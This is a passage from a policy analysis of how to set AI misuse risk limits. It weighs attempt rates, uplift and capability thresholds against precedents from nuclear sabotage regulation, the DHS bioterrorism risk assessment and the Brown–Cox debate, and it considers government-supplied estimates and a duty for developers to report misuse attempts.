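An unconditional limit also lets a regulator compare risks of different kinds. Koessler and colleagues point out that cyber and biological risks can both be measured in expected deaths or dollars, so companies can spend their safety budgets consistently. Capability thresholds chosen without such estimates may correspond to very different levels of risk. But Koessler and colleagues add that risk estimates bring this benefit even without a limit. Comparisons also depend on how precise both estimates are,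 and setting a $68 billion cyber estimate beside a biological one with a 250-fold interval doesn't show which risk is larger.

The remaining argument for counting attempts is that a conditional limit can err in both directions. It can restrain a model that hardly anyone would misuse and pass one that adds a little to each of millions of crimes, as with models A and B. Koessler and colleagues made the first of these criticisms in 2024, when companies seemed to consider whether capabilities could cause large-scale harm but not how likely that harm was. They argued that this could make capability thresholds too restrictive.

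A defender of conditional limits can reply that too much caution about rare catastrophes is easier to correct than too little, because a company can later lift an unnecessary restriction but can't recall open weights or undo an epidemic. Even so, while an unnecessary restriction is in place, researchers developing vaccines lose help they would have used.

A limit that includes the attempt rate accounts for small uplift at scale, but it catches model B only if somebody knows B's uplift. B raises the success rate by half a percentage point, and a trial would need about 14,000 attempts in each group to detect that. The regulator would probably have to infer the uplift from crime statistics after the release.

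Only a limit that counts attempts gives developers credit for reducing them, for example by monitoring accounts and reporting users to the police. Koessler and colleagues also value risk thresholds because they let developers choose among safety measures, so regulators don't have to prescribe methods that may soon be out of date. But nobody seems to have measured how many attackers give up because of monitoring, so a company could claim a large reduction in attempts that no one could check.

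### Nuclear plants and the specified attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals in 1986 that set out how much risk from reactor accidents it considered acceptable. It left out sabotage because it had no way to measure the risk of it. A later Commission paper on updating the goals still lists sabotage among the subjects they don't address.

A citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, challenged this approach when the Commission licensed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. The group wanted the Commission to consider the risk of sabotage separately. The Commission replied that existing methods couldn't estimate this risk. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit (1989) sided with the Commission, finding that the group hadn't produced enough evidence. According to ELR's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a summary of the ruling, the court also held that the Commission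 didn't have to analyse the worst case.

The Commission specifies an attacker, called the design basis threat, that operators must defend their plants against. No one has to estimate how often such an attacker will turn up. AI companies do something similar when they write thresholds about a novice with a basic technical background or a team with millions of dollars.

This method only partly avoids the question of likelihood, because somebody still has to decide which attackers are plausible enough to prepare for. A private guard force, for example, presumably doesn't have to prepare for an attacker with a fighter jet. Unneeded caution also has different effects at a nuclear plant and an AI company. If a specified attacker never comes to a nuclear plant, the operator has paid for guards it didn't need, but the plant has generated electricity throughout. If an AI company blocks a capability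 because of an attack that nobody attempts, everyone with a legitimate use for that capability loses it.

Security engineers who protect buildings and other sites use a formula much like N × p × h:

risk = probability of attack × chance that the defence fails × consequence

Security analysts often set the probability of attack to 1 because they can't estimate it. The result is the expected loss given an attack, which they can use to decide where a site needs better protection.

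Setting the probability of an attack to 1 can mislead anyone who compares sites. Suppose a warehouse's defence would fail 20% of the time, with a loss of $1 billion, and a laboratory's would fail 5% of the time, with a loss of $10 billion. The expected loss given an attack is $200 million at the warehouse and $500 million at the laboratory. But if thieves attack the warehouse once in ten years and the laboratory once in a century, the expected yearly losses are $20 million and $5 million, and the warehouse should get priority.

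Setting N, the number of attempts a year, to 1 is cautious for a rare event but makes no sense for common crimes. With N set to 1, model A adds $1 billion of expected harm and model B adds $1,000. But criminals make two million attempts a year with B, which brings its expected harm to $2 billion a year.

### The American bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), by contrast, estimated how likely attacks were. Its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment covered 28 biological agents, 27 natural and one engineered to resist drugs. Experts assigned probabilities to each stage of an attack, including the choice of target and agent. DHS combined these with models of the consequences and ranked the agents by risk. The first stage covered how often a terrorist group starts an attack, which corresponds closely to N.

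The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, noted in its 2008 review that DHS had borrowed its method from studies of reactor accidents. DHS applied the method to terrorism, although the nuclear industry's regulator had declined to use it for sabotage.

The review committee objected mainly to treating terrorists' decisions as random events. Experts can estimate the chance of an earthquake from past earthquakes, but a terrorist looks at the defences and picks a weak point. The National Research Council concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst would start from what terrorists want, the resources they have and the defences they can see, then work out what they would probably do.

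In the commentary *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argued that the same method would have made the attacks of September 2001 look insignificant. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center as a target and using aircraft as weapons, and multiplying those probabilities by the number of deaths would have produced a very small number.

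The al-Qaeda example seems to show two separate errors. The first would be underestimating the probabilities by ignoring al-Qaeda's reasoning. The second would be dismissing scenarios one at a time because each has a small expected toll, even if the estimates are correct. Suppose an attack on one target by one method had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and would kill 3,000 people. That is 0.3 expected deaths a year, but 1,000 such scenarios would total 300. An analyst who dismissed each scenario separately would miss all 300 deaths. An AI limit that applied to each type of attack separately could lead to the same error.

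The committee recommended deleting the stage for the frequency of attacks, which it called a "distracting embellishment". It also recommended deleting the stage for repeated attacks. DHS had calculated the expected number of attacks incorrectly, and the committee thought that every assumption in the model would change after a first attack. Without those stages, the assessment would estimate risk given that a group starts an attack.

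This falls short of endorsing conditional limits. The committee also criticised DHS for publishing only relative risks, because officials need some sense of how large the probabilities and consequences are. They can't judge the size of a yearly risk without a rate of attacks. The committee's alternative models would be better at predicting which attack a determined group would choose than how many such groups exist, and predicting the number of groups is the harder problem for an AI limit.

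The National Research Council advised against basing any decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. DHS objected in its reply that some of the recommendations went far beyond a review of methods and that the President had prescribed the assessment's scope. The reply's attachments include a May 2008 letter to the president of the Academies contesting one of the committee's main recommendations, and a summary by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt of a poll of risk and decision analysts. In public, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

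The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made nearly the opposite criticism of DHS's approach. It thought the department concentrated on vulnerabilities and severe scenarios and paid little attention to what was known about adversaries' intentions. The results therefore did not show how much to worry about bioterrorism compared with other threats, such as natural epidemics or other kinds of terrorism. The same criticism applies to a limit on AI risk given an attempt.

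### The dispute between Ezell and Brown

Two years later, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of such methods for terrorism. They recommended expected consequences as a useful first indicator of risk, and calculated them by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and its consequences. They argued that all probabilities, in engineering as well as terrorism, depend on what the analyst currently knows.

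Gerald Brown, who had served on the review committee, and Tony Cox disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argued that attackers, unlike reactors, can respond to the analysis itself. Suppose a government ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker avoids the top two because the government will have prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The attacker will choose the middle one, so the ranking itself will have made the estimate wrong. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might copy whatever the government ranks as most likely to succeed. That ranking would come true even if the government had drawn it up at random.

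They also criticised the phrase "given that it occurs". This criticism matters for anyone who hopes that a conditional limit avoids the problem of intent, because the conditional success rate depends on when attackers choose to act. Suppose that each day's chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. An attacker who acts as soon as it exceeds 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who holds out for 90% waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. Would-be attackers could also wait for a more capable AI model, and then both N and p would rise after its release.

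In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker will choose one of two targets. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts deaths at either to 200,000. An analyst who assumes that the attacker will choose B because it is more likely to succeed will protect B heavily.

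The attacker may do some research first, however. If the research shows whether B would work, the attacker will choose B 60% of the time and otherwise try A. The table extends their calculation to an attacker who can research both targets, and who prefers A if both would work:

| What the attacker can find out | Chance of any attack | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths, B protected heavily | Expected deaths, both protected lightly |
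|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 100% | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 72% | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

By their own numbers, Brown and Cox seem to be mistaken in describing the last case as the one with the lowest risk. They reason that only in that case might no attack take place. An attack is less likely there because the attacker calls off attacks that would have failed, but a successful attack is more likely than when the attacker knows nothing. An AI system that accurately told terrorists which of their plans would fail could likewise reduce the attempt rate while increasing the harm, so a fall in N is reassuring only if p hasn't risen by a larger factor.

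They propose that the defender list every attack probability consistent with what is known, rather than look for one correct probability, and then pick the action with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In the table, that action is to protect both targets lightly, which keeps the expected loss at or below 144,000 deaths.

Righetti knew of this debate when he estimated the risk of lone attackers making viruses. He drew on the wider literature's advice to keep models simple, explain the threat in words as well as numbers, and reflect a representative range of expert opinion. He also published an online calculator that lets readers replace his assumptions, including N, with their own. But N is still an input, which is what the committee objected to in 2008.

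### Using an overall limit to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues would use both kinds of limit, for different purposes. A company or regulator first decides how much yearly risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the routes from an AI system's abilities to harm, and uses the model to find the level of ability at which risk would become unacceptable without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company checks its systems against it day to day.

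They argue that risk thresholds should "inform" these decisions without determining them, because current risk estimates are too unreliable for a strict rule. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run extra evaluations, before going ahead. There could also be two thresholds. Risk above the upper one would be unacceptable. Between the two, the company would have to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a rule that British regulators developed for workplace safety.

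The nuclear safety goals work in a similar way. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the 1986 statement was not a regulation, but it influenced the guidelines staff use to decide whether to require changes at existing plants.

Under this design, developers would have to document their risk models, including an attempt rate, and show how they derived each capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk. Regulators would have to say how much risk is acceptable, since Koessler and colleagues consider them the most legitimate body to decide. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally preferred that neither companies nor governments set thresholds alone. They didn't agree on how to justify particular thresholds, and the survey may have made thresholds seem desirable because respondents were never explicitly asked whether they are appropriate.

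The Frontier Model Forum cautiously favours risk thresholds. It expects them to offer a more direct basis for decisions if reliable estimation methods become available, and wants many parties to discuss them before anyone sets them. But a threshold that only informs decisions is easy to ignore. If a company publishes a risk threshold and a capability threshold but not the calculation that connects them, an outsider can't tell whether the risk threshold influenced the capability threshold.

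### A conditional limit with a cautious attempt rate

A stricter version would calculate the conditional limit directly. If L is the unconditional limit and Nc is a deliberately high estimate of the attempt rate, the largest permitted uplift is

Δp = L / (Nc × h)

This reverses the break-even calculation. The developer would only have to show that its model's uplift is below Δp. Brown and Cox's remedy is a precedent for choosing the least favourable attempt rate in a plausible range.

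Righetti calculated yearly risk from a laboratory result, and running his model backwards shows what the rule would demand. Suppose that the limit is $10 billion a year, and that a successful attack kills 2.5 million people at his value per death. The table uses three of the estimates of how often science graduates make attempts. Group sizes are for an 80% chance of detecting the permitted rise from a starting rate of 1%:

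| Attempts per year | Largest permitted rise in laboratory success | People needed in each group of a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88 percentage points | Fewer than 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 percentage points | About 250 |
| 2 | 0.44 percentage points | About 10,000 |

Almost any model would pass at the lowest attempt rate. At the highest, no trial of practical size could show that a model complies, so the limit would effectively ban any model that might help attackers. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, as Righetti assumes, the permitted rise in the middle row would fall from 4.4 points to about 1.7.

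The regulator would have to choose Nc, defend it publicly and decide how cautious to be. Developers would need much larger trials than they run now. They might reasonably complain if the regulator also chose cautious values for h and for the chance of avoiding the police, because the safety margins would multiply. It would be fairer to put all the caution into one stated factor, so that everyone can see how large the total margin is.

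### An attempt rate from the government

Governments know more than companies about who wants to carry out attacks, so a government could supply N without publishing it. Officials could combine N with h and the overall limit, then tell developers only the permitted uplift. The specified attacker for nuclear plants is a partial precedent, because the government judges the threat and the operator has to meet the resulting standard.

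Keeping the estimate secret would answer one of Brown and Cox's objections, because attackers couldn't adapt to it. But companies and the public couldn't check it. A government that wanted its AI industry to move quickly could choose a low N, just as a company could, and classification would hide that choice.

Access to intelligence doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. DHS had access in 2006, but its assessment still relied on expert probabilities that the review committee considered unsuitable. The National Research Council did accept data about threats and resources as proper model inputs. This suggests a more modest role for agencies. They would supply facts, such as how many groups have looked for biological expertise in the past year, and analysts would use them to estimate a range for N. Developers would have to accept a limit whose basis they couldn't fully see, and regulators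 would need staff with security clearances who understand both intelligence and AI evaluations.

### A duty to report attempts

Regulators could also improve N by requiring developers to report apparent attempts at misuse, then updating the estimate each year. There seems to be no published proposal for exactly this. Most of the experts polled by Schuett and colleagues agreed that a company should tell the public and the main parties concerned when its system exceeds a threshold, but that duty does not cover the people who misuse the system.

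A report of an attempt changes the estimate by an amount that depends on how many attempts the companies catch. Suppose that the regulator's starting estimate is 0.5 attempts a year, and that it gives this estimate the weight of two years of observation (in statistical terms, a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 2). One year of reports would change it as follows:

| Share of attempts that companies detect | New estimate after no reports | New estimate after two reports |
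|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 a year | 1.0 a year |
| 50% | 0.40 a year | 1.2 a year |
| 10% | 0.48 a year | 1.4 a year |

If companies detect only a tenth of attempts, a year with no reports should barely lower the estimated attempt rate, while two reports should nearly triple it. A regulator who took a lack of reports as strong evidence of few attempts would reward companies that don't look for them. The regulator would need a separate estimate of the detection rate, perhaps by having testers pose as attackers and counting how many the companies notice.

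Developers would have to agree on what counts as an attempt, including the minimum work it must involve, and share enough information to avoid counting the same person twice. They would probably object that reporting could harm users' privacy and their own reputations, since a company with good monitoring would report more attempts than a careless one. Regulators would have to protect the reports and correct for changes in monitoring. Even then, the reports would contain almost no information about people who use open-weight models on their own computers.
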